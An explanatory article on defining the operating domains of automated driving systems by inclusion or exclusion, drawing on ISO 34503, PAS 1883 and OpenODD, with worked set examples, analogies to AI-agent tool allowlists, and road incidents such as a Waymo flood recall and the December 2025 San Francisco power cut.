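# Defining what an automated system may do: permissive and restrictive operating domains, allowlists and denylists

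## What does it mean to define an operating domain by inclusion or by exclusion?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic, that engineers have designed an automated driving system (ADS) to handle. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at levels 3 to 5 of the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering society. Engineers can define the domain by listing the conditions it includes, so that anything unlisted is outside it, or by listing the conditions it excludes, so that anything unlisted is inside it. People who set limits for software, including AI agents, make the same choice when they list permitted or forbidden programs, commands and websites.

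The operator of a driverless shuttle that carries visitors around a park and the streets next to it might write that the shuttle may drive on park paths and residential streets, in dry weather and light rain. The operator might instead write that it may not drive on main roads or motorways, or in heavy rain or snow. Both texts describe the same service if those are the only four kinds of road and four kinds of weather considered. But if it hails, the shuttle must stay in its garage under the list of permitted conditions, while under the list of forbidden conditions it may drive, even though nobody decided that it could cope with hail.

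### Domains, taxonomies and lists

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE's standard J3016 and covers the operating conditions under which a system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, writes standards for automotive development and testing. Its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable language for describing ODDs, distinguishes the ODD, which specifies the conditions a system can handle, from the operational domain, which is the conditions the vehicle actually encounters. A parked shuttle can therefore leave its ODD without moving if the weather becomes worse than the system can handle.

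A domain definition takes its terms from a taxonomy, a structured list of attributes such as road types and weather (some sources call it an ontology). *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification known as PAS 1883, sorts these attributes under three headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (things that move). Each heading has finer entries. Rain, for instance, has five suggested classes, from light (under 2.5 mm an hour) to cloudburst (over 100 mm an hour).

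A restrictive definition includes only the elements its author lists, whereas a permissive definition includes everything except the elements its author lists. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes permissive definitions in nearly the same terms.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a browser, a payment service or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *allowlist* as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision". Its definition of a blocklist, another name for a denylist, is the same except that "blocked" replaces "allowed".

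Neither glossary entry covers what happens to an element that is missing from the list. That depends on a separate decision, the default, which may be to allow the element, deny it, or ask a person. In common usage, the name of the list implies the default. In TechTarget's *Allowlisting vs blocklisting Benefits and challenges*, anything missing from an allowlist is denied access, while anything missing from a blocklist is granted it. But an author can still write down the list and forget to specify the default.

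The sample text in PAS 1883, for example, allows motorways, radial roads and distributor roads, and disallows minor roads. Slip roads, the ramps by which vehicles join and leave a motorway, have their own entry in the taxonomy but appear in neither list, and the sample gives no default for unlisted roads. Whether the vehicle may leave a motorway therefore depends on whether the reader takes unlisted roads to be allowed or disallowed.

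In the same document, Khastgir reproduces the domain of an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in two forms. The written form lists what is permitted: shared space, wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm an hour, light and moderate snow, and four surface conditions (mirage, snow, standing water and wet road). It does not mention ice or flooding. The checklist form has a row for each and marks both "no". The two forms therefore agree only if the reader treats anything the written form omits as excluded.

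### The set formulation

A little set notation shows exactly where the two methods part. Let *U* be the set of all elements that the taxonomy can describe. Let *I* be the elements that an author lists as included and *E* the elements that an author lists as excluded. Then:

- the restrictive domain is *I*;
- the permissive domain is *U* ∖ *E*, that is, everything in *U* that is not in *E*.

If *U* is fixed and *I* = *U* ∖ *E*, the two definitions give the same set, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. An author can keep the list short by listing inclusions for a narrow domain and exclusions for a wide one.

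Suppose someone adds a set *N* of new elements to the taxonomy and nobody edits the domain definition. The restrictive domain is still *I*, but the permissive domain grows by all of *N*, from *U* ∖ *E* to (*U* ∪ *N*) ∖ *E* = (*U* ∖ *E*) ∪ *N*.

In the shuttle example, *U* has eight elements: four roads and four kinds of weather. The permitted and forbidden lists have four entries each. If we add hail and car parks to *U* without changing either list, the restrictive domain still has four elements, while the permissive domain grows from four to six.

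Counting elements understates the growth, because a vehicle always encounters road and weather together. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) therefore represents the operational domain as a set of combinations, each with one value for every attribute, and the ODD as the subset of combinations that satisfy every statement in the specification. Before the addition, the shuttle's taxonomy contains 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of road and weather, and each definition admits 2 × 2 = 4 of them. After the addition, the permissive definition admits three roads and three kinds of weather, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 pairs.

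| | Before | After adding hail and car parks |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the taxonomy | 8 | 10 |
| Elements in the restrictive domain | 4 | 4 |
| Elements in the permissive domain | 4 | 6 |
| Road-and-weather pairs in the taxonomy | 16 | 25 |
| Pairs in the restrictive domain | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs in the permissive domain | 4 | 9 |

The two new words have more than doubled the permissive domain, although the vehicle has not changed. The eight original elements still have the same status under both definitions, so the choice of method matters only for elements the author did not list.

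If an agent has twelve tools, its owner can put four on a denylist or the other eight on an allowlist, and either way the agent may use the same eight. If a software update then adds three tools, the agent may use eleven under the denylist but still only eight under the allowlist.

A shell accepts infinitely many different commands, so *U* is infinite, and a finite list of individually permitted commands cannot allow the same set as a finite list of individually forbidden ones, even at the start. People who write these lists solve this by using patterns and ranges. Shakeri similarly notes that a driving ODD may contain infinitely many values, while its specification is a finite set of statements, each of which fixes a range.

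### How the universe grows

*U* is a vocabulary, so it can grow without any change in the world. For example, the current British guidance, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for describing ODDs, states that no practical definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place where a vehicle will operate. ASAM therefore treats completeness as relative to a taxonomy. A definition can settle the status of every element in the taxonomy, but the taxonomy itself can never be exhaustive.

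An author can thus leave out an element that the taxonomy contains, like the slip road, or one that the taxonomy has no word for. ASAM illustrates the second case with a taxonomy that has four classes of rainfall: low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. An author who works by inclusion only has to write that low and medium rainfall are allowed. An author who works by exclusion and wants to keep the vehicle out of cloudbursts cannot write the rule until somebody adds "cloudburst" to the taxonomy, because *E* has to be a subset of *U* in the notation above.

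On ASAM's account, a cloudburst is outside the scope of both permissive and restrictive definitions until the taxonomy has a term for it. Once the term is added, a cloudburst stays outside a restrictive domain but falls inside a permissive one unless the author excludes it. According to an earlier design document for Connected Places Catapult's *Multi User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a British library of test scenarios, it is "unclear" under a permissive definition whether an element missing from the taxonomy is allowed. The concept paper quotes this document too, and its description seems to fit a vehicle on the road better. The vehicle can meet a cloudburst even if the taxonomy has no term for it, and a system with no category for cloudbursts will probably classify one under a category it does have.

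However, a restrictive domain stays as it was only when the author lists individual elements. Most taxonomies are trees, and authors often list a whole branch. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) uses tractors as an example. If the attribute "tractor" is permissive, the domain includes every tractor. If it is restrictive, the domain includes only the tractors that the author specifies. Since naming each machine would be impractical, the author can name a group, such as green tractors, which includes all green tractors unless a further limit, such as 200 kW of power, narrows it. Felske and colleagues recommend treating the domain as restrictive overall and each mentioned attribute as permissive. Under that rule, a new model of green tractor enters a restrictive domain without anyone deciding to add it. Similarly, if an allowlist gives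 an agent a web browser with no limit on sites, the agent can visit new sites without anyone deciding to allow them.

Attributes that always have some value create another complication. A restrictive definition that leaves out hail simply requires its absence, but leaving out illumination cannot work the same way, because it is always day, night or something between. Suppose the shuttle's taxonomy gains an illumination attribute with the values day and night. The permissive domain doubles from four combinations to eight, because it allows night driving as well as day driving. The restrictive domain, read literally, drops from four to none, because neither day nor night is on the list and every trip happens in one or the other. As a partial remedy, ASAM suggests explicitly defining attributes that need a number, such as lane width, in either mode, because an author cannot simply include or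 exclude them. The same advice would work for illumination.

Skoglund and colleagues object to the set notation. They point out that a permissive ODD works directly on the ODD, as an inverted restrictive definition, rather than computing a difference from a universal set. Their software builds each ODD from a template with default values, which an engineer overrides where necessary, and they note that the same technique could reproduce a permissive definition. This is a fair point about implementation, but it doesn't change the result above. When a new field is added to the template, the domain grows by *N* only if the field's default value is "inside".

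### Wrongful admission and wrongful refusal

A domain definition can wrongly admit a condition or an action that should have been excluded (a wrongful admission), or exclude one that would have been safe and useful (a wrongful refusal). If *S* is the set of situations the system can actually handle and *D* is the domain as written, the wrongful admissions are *D* ∖ *S* and the wrongful refusals are *S* ∖ *D*.

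Suppose the shuttle can handle car parks but would skid on hail. After the taxonomy grows, the permissive definition's only errors are that it admits three unsafe combinations, hail on each of the three kinds of road. The restrictive definition's only errors are that it refuses two safe combinations, car parks in dry weather and car parks in light rain. For unlisted elements, then, the default determines which kind of error can occur. The number of errors depends on how much of *N* is safe, which the list's author usually does not know.

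For listed elements the pattern is reversed. An operator who lists light rain as permitted without noticing that it blinds a sensor causes a wrongful admission under a restrictive definition, while one who forbids main roads that the shuttle could handle causes a wrongful refusal under a permissive definition. An allowlist therefore protects against conditions its author forgot, but not against errors of judgment about the conditions it includes.

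People also tend to notice a wrongful refusal sooner than a wrongful admission. When a shuttle wrongly refuses to enter a car park, it stands idle at the entrance and somebody complains. But if the definition wrongly lets the shuttle drive in hail, nobody may notice the error until the first hailstorm.

### The words "permissive" and "restrictive"

The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" are easy to confuse. In a domain definition, a list of allowed things is the restrictive mode because it excludes everything not listed, whereas in ordinary language a rule that allows something is permissive. ASAM warns that "The court allows act x" is permissive language to a lawyer, while the same expression in an ODD denotes a restrictive mode. Computer security terms can cause similar confusion. One US government definition in NIST's glossary describes a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception",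 which blocks everything not specifically allowed even though its name includes "allow".

The terms are confusing partly because ASAM's concept paper uses them at two levels. A permissive statement puts an element inside the domain, and a restrictive statement puts one outside. When applied to a whole definition, the words instead describe the default for elements that no statement mentions. A statement that motorways are suitable is therefore permissive, and it fits naturally in a restrictive definition. From here on, the two words refer to the default unless the text specifies a single attribute or statement.

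| Mode of the definition | What the author lists | Default for the rest | Name in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | What is inside | Outside, or deny | Allowlist |
| Permissive | What is outside | Inside, or allow | Denylist or blocklist |

A restrictive definition can cover a larger operating domain than a permissive one. A list of four hundred permitted entries may include most of a country's roads, while a few broad exclusions may rule out almost all of them.

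## How do ISO 34503 and related driving standards treat the two modes?

ISO and ASAM have both written standards for defining an ODD, and both drew on PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020. ISO 34503 came out in August 2023. ASAM describes the ISO 34503 format as one "for use by regulators and non-coders", whereas ASAM's own OpenODD is for software, such as programs that select test scenarios for a vehicle.

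ASAM recommends making the definition as a whole restrictive and mixing inclusions and exclusions freely inside it. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) gives the main safety argument for a restrictive default.

### ISO 34503 and the British guides

The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 contains a taxonomy but lets users choose the format of the definition. Khastgir put sample checklists and texts in an annex, without rules for writing them. ISO 34503 covers both the taxonomy, in clauses 8 to 11, and the definition format, in clause 12, which includes the "type of definition mode" (12.2) and inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements (12.4). The standard therefore treats the mode of a definition separately from the statements inside it, and neither heading indicates a preferred mode.

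Authors need conditional statements because some limits apply only to combinations of elements. One sample text in PAS 1883 allows motorways, radial roads and distributor roads, but excludes motorways in rainfall. If the weather is either wet or dry, the three road types give six combinations, and the exception leaves five. Separate lists of roads and weather conditions cannot produce those five in either mode, because they allow every permitted road in every permitted weather condition. Khastgir notes that a checklist may have the same weakness.

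ISO 34503 applies mainly to levels 3 and 4. A level 5 system can operate everywhere, so its ODD is unlimited, equivalent to a permissive definition with no exclusions. For real systems, ISO calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stable stop when it leaves its domain. If the vehicle identifies a condition that its definition doesn't mention, that is a reason to stop under a restrictive definition but not under a permissive one.

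The taxonomy has already grown between standards. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 mentions air temperature only in a note, alongside hail and solar flares, as something authors may take into account. ISO 34503 lists it as a separate entry under weather. When someone reads an old definition that omits temperature against the newer taxonomy, they therefore face the same difficulty as with one that omits illumination.

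BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the international standard. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) has more on the grammar of definitions and more examples, and omits what ISO 34503 superseded. It includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time, according to the scope statement for the revision, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*. Such detail affects where the boundary lies in either mode. Rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, as Khastgir points out, so the rate at the vehicle may be far above the average. A limit of 10 mm an hour is therefore ambiguous unless the definition gives the period and area over which to measure it.

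### The default for the whole definition in OpenODD

ASAM's concept paper separates individual statements from the default for the whole definition. In one of its two candidate languages, a statement marks an element as SUITABLE or UNSUITABLE, and a separate line sets the mode for everything else. One example, a restrictive definition, marks motorways as suitable and junctions as unsuitable. The statement about junctions is redundant because a restrictive definition already excludes anything it does not mention. An exclusion changes a restrictive definition only when it removes something from a broader inclusion, as in "rural roads except motorways".

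ASAM wants authors to be able to mix both kinds of statement, but makes them responsible for checking that a combination doesn't change the scope by accident. It recommends the restrictive mode for the whole definition, mostly for reasons of convenience. It calls this mode particularly handy when the author starts from an existing taxonomy or describes a narrow domain. An imported taxonomy may contain many entries the author has never considered, and in restrictive mode these stay outside the domain until the author names them or a category above them. ASAM also allows the permissive mode, which it considers useful for wide domains.

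According to the concept paper, the only required parts of an OpenODD definition are its mode and a reference to a taxonomy. A definition with no statements is therefore valid. In restrictive mode it excludes everything in the taxonomy, and in permissive mode it includes everything. ASAM gives the example of a taxonomy with three classes of lane width, the lowest of which is under 2 m. A blank permissive definition implies that the vehicle can handle all three, although a vehicle of ordinary size is unlikely to fit in a lane 1.5 m wide. A restrictive definition left blank is less dangerous because it does not allow the vehicle to operate anywhere.

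The concept paper also contains a mistake whose effect depends on the mode. ASAM writes a restrictive definition for a T-junction in both candidate languages. One version allows only left-hand traffic, but the other marks left-hand traffic as unsuitable and doesn't mention right-hand traffic. Because the definition is restrictive, the second version permits neither side of the road, so the vehicle's domain is empty. If the definition were permissive, right-hand traffic would be allowed by default, and a vehicle meant for Britain would be allowed only in countries that drive on the right, such as France.

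ASAM began a project in August 2022 to turn the concept paper into a standard, and released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). The datasheet lists "modular rules for inclusion or exclusion" among the key components, so the standard has kept explicit inclusion and exclusion statements. The datasheet does not mention a permissive or restrictive mode for the whole definition, so it does not show whether the standard kept the global default.

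The default may be even more important in the new standard, because users can translate a definition from one format into another, for example from YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) into a spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet has a row for each listed element but does not state the default, its reader will not know whether unlisted elements are allowed.

### Conditions that the taxonomy does not contain

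Connected Places Catapult bases its argument for restrictive definitions on the words "specifically designed" in SAE's definition of an ODD. Engineers are unlikely to have designed a system specifically for a condition that nobody foresaw, so such a condition should be outside the ODD. A restrictive definition excludes it automatically, while a permissive definition leaves its status unclear.

The argument also applies to conditions that the taxonomy contains but the author overlooked. If nobody thought about hail when writing the definition, there is a fair chance that nobody designed the vehicle for it either. But this argument is about what an ODD means, and doesn't show that unforeseen conditions are dangerous. A vehicle may cope with conditions nobody designed it for, in which case keeping it out is a wrongful refusal.

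ASAM quotes this argument and includes a similar table to the one in the Catapult document, but two of the rows differ:

| Element | Source | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Connected Places Catapult | Inside | Outside |
| Listed | ASAM | Outside | Inside |
| Unlisted, but in the taxonomy | Both | Outside | Inside |
| Missing from the taxonomy | Connected Places Catapult | Outside | Undefined |
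| Missing from the taxonomy | ASAM | Outside, even if the taxonomy gains it later | Outside, but inside once the taxonomy gains it |

The disagreement about listed elements is only verbal, because Connected Places Catapult is describing whole definitions and ASAM single statements.

The disagreement about missing elements is more substantial. ASAM required the OpenODD language to place every situation either inside or outside the domain. An "undefined" result would break that rule, which is probably why the concept paper gives a definite answer instead. That answer makes sense for a program that compares a definition with a taxonomy, but less sense for a vehicle on the road.

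Connected Places Catapult suggests adding an entry called "other" at each level of the taxonomy to cover everything that has no term of its own. An author could then write a permissive definition that excludes unusual junctions without naming them all. PAS 1883 has a similar entry for lanes, "other special purpose lanes", and one of its sample checklists marks it "no". If a later version of the taxonomy gives one of the unusual junctions its own term, that junction is no longer part of "other", and a permissive definition will allow it unless the definition also excludes the new term.

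A restrictive definition doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will detect an unforeseen condition, because the system that monitors whether the vehicle is inside its domain has its own design limits. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of an asteroid landing on a highway, and doubts that a reasonable regulator would require every vehicle to detect it. A restrictive domain excludes asteroids unless it lists them, but a vehicle that fails to detect one will keep driving.

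### The cloudburst example

In ASAM's rainfall example, the taxonomy starts with low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm, and later gains "cloudburst". One author allows low and medium rainfall. Another wants to allow everything except cloudbursts.

| Step | Rainfall classes in the restrictive domain | Rainfall classes in the permissive domain |
|---|---|---|
| Original taxonomy | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Someone adds "cloudburst" | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
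| The authors revise their definitions | 2 of 5 (no change needed) | 4 of 5 |

The permissive domain explicitly contains cloudbursts between the second and third steps. This could last for years if nobody tells the author that the taxonomy has changed. Connected Places Catapult recommends tying every definition to one version of the taxonomy, having software check the version, and building a migration tool that shows authors any changes in meaning. With these precautions, the permissive definition would stay at the first step until its author reviewed the new word.

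The example depends on a taxonomy that names kinds of rain without defining them by rate. The optional classes in PAS 1883 cover every rate of rainfall, including cloudbursts, so no rate can be missing, although the classes can still change. Heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm an hour in both PAS 1883 and ASAM's sample attributes, but only PAS 1883 sets an upper limit, at 50 mm an hour. A storm of 120 mm an hour is therefore heavy rain on ASAM's scale and a cloudburst in PAS 1883. If a definition allows heavy rain, switching scales can bring the storm into the domain or take it out, even if the definition is restrictive.

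An author can avoid this problem by setting a numerical limit. For example, the off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park allowed rain up to 10 mm an hour, which excludes a cloudburst however the taxonomy classifies it.

### Inheritance from parent to child entries

Khastgir's PAS 1883 lets people choose how general to make their definition of an operating domain, but anyone who uses a high-level attribute "shall comply with all the sub-attributes", including those the definition doesn't mention. For instance, the taxonomy has five kinds of roundabout, each with or without signals, and five kinds of intersection, so anyone who allows "junctions" without further detail must cover all fifteen kinds.

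A restrictive definition is thus permissive below each of its entries. ISO 34503 has a similar rule, which refers to "predefined" sub-attributes. The word suggests that authors are responsible for entries that already exist, and perhaps not for those added later.

OpenODD's concept paper also uses inheritance, so if a definition marks junctions as unsuitable, every type of junction is unsuitable. Users can extend the taxonomy, and a new element becomes a child of an existing one unless they specify another relationship. In one of ASAM's examples, a user adds "my_special_T-junction" under "T-junction". If a restrictive definition allows T-junctions, the special one is inside the domain too, although the person who wrote the definition may not have known about it.

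To find an element's status, a reader moves up the tree to the first entry that the definition lists. The element has that entry's status, and the global mode applies only if there is no such entry. So if someone adds "cloudburst" under "rainfall", it is inside the operating domain when a restrictive definition allows rainfall in general, and outside when a permissive definition excludes rainfall in general.

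| What the definition lists | Global mode | Status of a cloudburst added under "rainfall" |
|---|---|---|
| "Rainfall" as suitable | Restrictive | Inside |
| "Low" and "medium" as suitable | Restrictive | Outside |
| "Rainfall" as unsuitable | Permissive | Outside |
| Nothing about rainfall | Permissive | Inside |

Geofences, which limit a vehicle to an area on a map, raise the same issue. A geofence restricts the domain by excluding everything beyond it, but if the definition relies on the fence alone, the domain changes whenever the roads inside do. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends that the definition state which changes to the road network are acceptable and treat any others as departures from the domain.

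Felske and colleagues explicitly combine a restrictive domain with permissive entries in their agricultural framework, and illustrate the consequences with an autonomous tractor that cultivates fields. The tractor's domain at first includes "Fields in Europe". They write scenarios that fit this description and look for any that the tractor should not face. One scenario, set in the foothills of the Austrian Alps, shows that the entry allows fields with slopes of 10% or more. They narrow the entry to fields with slopes of up to 10%, and later to fields in Germany. They also exclude snow on the ground after it appears in another scenario.

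This is a sensible way to find out what a broad entry permits, but it depends on someone thinking of the right scenario. The tractor and its limits are hypothetical, so the example shows how the method works but doesn't test how many problems it would catch. Felske and colleagues warn that developers must test permissive boundaries adequately when they validate the machine.

They also exclude people at least 2 m tall, because the imagined algorithm might mistake them for trees. Neither mode can make this exclusion workable, because a tall person can walk into the field at any time. Connected Places Catapult argues that a reasonable ODD for a level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that can be predicted before the vehicle commits to entering them. On that view, a vehicle may exclude cyclists if it stays on roads closed to them, but a motorway vehicle cannot reasonably exclude being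 overtaken. The tractor's developers would need to fence the field or improve the algorithm.

### When the restrictive reading is less cautious

A restrictive default is the cautious choice when a definition describes what a vehicle can do. However, engineers also describe the places where vehicles will operate. ISO calls the conditions a vehicle is expected to face there the target operational domain. If *T* is the set of those conditions and *D* is the vehicle's ODD, the vehicle suits the place without further safeguards only if every condition in *T* is also in *D* (*T* ⊆ *D*).

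Making *D* too large and making *T* too small are equally dangerous. A cautious engineer should therefore describe the vehicle restrictively, treating any unlisted condition as outside its domain, and describe the place permissively, assuming that an unlisted condition may well occur there.

In an ASAM example that fits this reasoning, a city's description excludes lorries from the traffic, while a vehicle's definition excludes cyclists. Since the city's description excludes only lorries, ASAM concludes that cyclists may be present. The city also has fog, snow and dense traffic, none of which the vehicle can handle, so the vehicle may not drive there in automated mode. Engineers who read the city's description restrictively would miss the cyclists.

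The same problem arises when engineers use an ODD to choose tests. Connected Places Catapult imagines a taxonomy with 26 features, A to Z. A restrictive definition allows C to Y, and a permissive one prohibits A, B and Z. With either definition, engineers would search a scenario database for every scenario without A, B or Z. If the taxonomy then gains a 27th feature, the restrictive search leaves out every scenario that contains it, because the definition doesn't list it, but the permissive search still returns those scenarios.

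The vehicle may then not be tested on a feature that it will encounter in reality. Connected Places Catapult concludes that both modes can lead to hazardous errors when a taxonomy changes, and that choosing one mode over the other is unlikely to prevent them. This is a good reason to check versions, but the two errors are not quite equivalent. If a restrictive definition also controls where the vehicle drives, the vehicle will stop when it recognises the new feature, so the missing tests matter less. They matter most when the vehicle cannot recognise or avoid the feature.

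### Why the Pkl formalisation is restrictive

Skoglund and colleagues chose the restrictive mode when they encoded ISO 34503's taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. They set the permissive mode aside "at this time" because their templates could reproduce it, and they do not argue that the restrictive mode is safer. They call their definition restrictive because its author must specify the parameters explicitly.

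The author must specify only the parameters that have no default. In the example, the author enters a region, a direction of travel, a speed limit and whether the lane is in use. The finished definition also allows ordinary traffic lanes and excludes bus, tram and cycle lanes, because the template sets those values by default. So the effect of leaving an attribute out of a Pkl definition can vary by attribute, and whoever wrote the template has chosen that effect in advance.

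The direction of travel, by contrast, has no default, so the software will not produce a definition until the author chooses left-hand or right-hand traffic. Requiring a choice would have caught the mistake in ASAM's T-junction example, where the definition left no permitted side of the road. It also suits attributes such as illumination and temperature, which always have some value. But a template can require a choice only for attributes that its designer thought to include.

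## What goes wrong on the road under each mode?

A permissive definition can let a vehicle drive in conditions nobody designed it for, and a restrictive one can stop it in conditions it would have handled. In either mode, a vehicle can follow its definition only if it can detect the conditions the definition lists. Operators rarely publish which mode their definitions use, so road incidents can illustrate these errors but cannot show which mode causes more.

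Regulators publish short summaries that mix the two modes. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists the domains the department had approved by March 2025. Mercedes-Benz could operate its system on certain freeways, by day, at up to 40 mph, in "sufficient" weather. The entry excludes flooded highways, snowstorms, and heavy smoke, dust and fog. It is restrictive about roads but looks permissive about weather, since hail is allowed unless "sufficient" rules it out. The entry for Nuro, which makes delivery robots, instead lists the permitted conditions as dry or wet roads, light rain, and light to moderate fog. The entry for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, allowed "All rain, fog, and other conditions" at all speeds.

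### Untested conditions in a permissive domain

*Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study on defining domains for automated driving, states that a system's behaviour cannot be guaranteed to any level of safety outside its ODD. A permissive definition counts unlisted conditions as inside the ODD, where the developer is supposed to have evidence of safety, but it adds no such evidence.

Tests should supply that evidence, but engineers choose the tests by consulting the definition. Connected Places Catapult recommends that regulators test a vehicle only against scenarios that match its ODD. Engineers can use a restrictive definition as a checklist to make sure that each permitted condition has a test. A permissive definition lists only the conditions to leave out. Engineers will test the vehicle in hail if the scenario database happens to include it, but if it doesn't, nothing in the definition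 will alert them to the gap.

Test coverage statistics can also hide the gap between the ODD and the conditions a vehicle will actually meet. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) proposes two kinds of measure, one comparing test scenarios with the relevant details of the ODD and the other comparing them with recorded driving data. It leaves the question of how fully the ODD itself covers real conditions to future research.

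Suppose the operator of the park shuttle has tested all four combinations in its original permissive domain, so coverage is 100%. Adding hail and car parks to the taxonomy expands the domain to nine combinations and reduces coverage to 4/9, or 44%. The shuttle was just as untested in hail before the change, but the coverage figure excluded hail because it was not in the taxonomy. The comparison with driving data might have revealed the problem earlier if the data had included a hailstorm and somebody had labelled it correctly.

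Excluding a combination of features can also remove tests by accident. In an example from Connected Places Catapult, a vehicle cannot turn right at roundabouts, so engineers filter out scenarios that contain both a right turn and a roundabout. This also filters out a scenario in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and then left at a roundabout, although both manoeuvres are inside the domain. The labels apply to the whole scenario and do not record which junction each turn happens at.

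A Waymo recall from spring 2026 illustrates a wrongful admission. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that an empty car had come to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down, and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

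The sensors had worked, so the fault was in how the car responded. Waymo's interim remedy, made the same day, was nevertheless to change the approved scope of operation "to exclude additional operating conditions" with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Adding an exclusion after an incident is the usual way to repair a permissive definition, and its weakness is that the incident comes first. Mercedes-Benz's entry in the California list had excluded flooded highways a year earlier. But an author could also add such an exclusion to a restrictive definition with a broad entry for weather, so we can't tell from the remedy which mode Waymo uses.

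### Stops and lost service in a restrictive domain

A vehicle with a short restrictive definition will often end up outside its domain, and each time it must stop, get help or find another route.

The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows what can happen when many vehicles hesitate at once. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car might ask for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed some cars long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune describes cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in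 the middle of intersections, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo then suspended the service, told its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

This resembles a wrongful refusal, because the cars held back in a situation they could usually handle. It wasn't strictly a domain exit, since dark signals were apparently inside the domain. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

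Such a precaution can fail suddenly as a fleet grows. As an invented example, suppose that 20 people answer requests and each request takes one minute. They can keep up with 20 requests a minute. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 15 minutes. A check that takes a few seconds on an ordinary day can therefore block streets in a city-wide power cut. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

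Even a single stop can be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its domain and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the vehicle's own system was not designed for the site. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle following. They varied the braking and the follower's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this way of stopping can be unsafe.

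A restrictive definition replaces the risk of driving on in an unlisted condition with the risk of stopping. The risk of stopping is small in a park but may be large on a motorway.

Frequent exits also give operators a reason to write broader entries. An operator whose cars keep stopping for unusual weather could add hail, sleet and freezing fog one at a time, after testing each, or could add "all other weather", which would allow conditions that nobody had tested. "All rain, fog, and other conditions" could have the same effect in a restrictive definition. The phrase may rest on extensive testing, and the DMV's summary is much shorter than a full ODD, but a reader cannot tell from the summary which conditions anyone examined.

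According to Connected Places Catapult, a developer might draw a geofence around a single route, a list of individually assessed roads, or an entire city. Each defines where the system may drive, but a city-wide geofence may include streets that no engineer has looked at. A geofence also gives no information about changing conditions, such as roadworks.

### Conditions the vehicle cannot perceive

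A vehicle has to rely on its sensors, maps and information it receives from elsewhere. Let *p*(*x*) be the situation the vehicle perceives when the actual situation is *x*. The vehicle drives whenever *p*(*x*) is in its domain *D*, so in practice its domain is {*x* : *p*(*x*) ∈ *D*}, which may be quite different from *D*.

Suppose a restrictive definition lists open lanes, a permissive one excludes closed lanes, and the vehicle comes to a lane closed off with cones:

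| What the vehicle perceives | Restrictive definition | Permissive definition |
|---|---|---|
| A closed lane | Keeps out | Keeps out |
| An open lane | Lets the vehicle in | Lets the vehicle in |
| Something it cannot classify | Keeps out | Lets the vehicle in |

The mode matters only in the last row, where the vehicle detects something unfamiliar. If it misclassifies the closed lane as open with high confidence, a restrictive definition gives no protection.

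Some conditions are much easier to perceive than others. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an operating domain for automated driving on German motorways. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise even when no component is broken.) The domain requires a temperature between −20 °C and 50 °C, a friction coefficient between 0.15 and 1.2, no pedestrians or bicycles, and other vehicles that all drive forwards. A thermometer can measure the temperature. The friction of the road ahead is harder to judge, and a vehicle may detect that it is too low only when its tyres start to slip. A wrong-way driver can violate the requirement about other vehicles at any moment.

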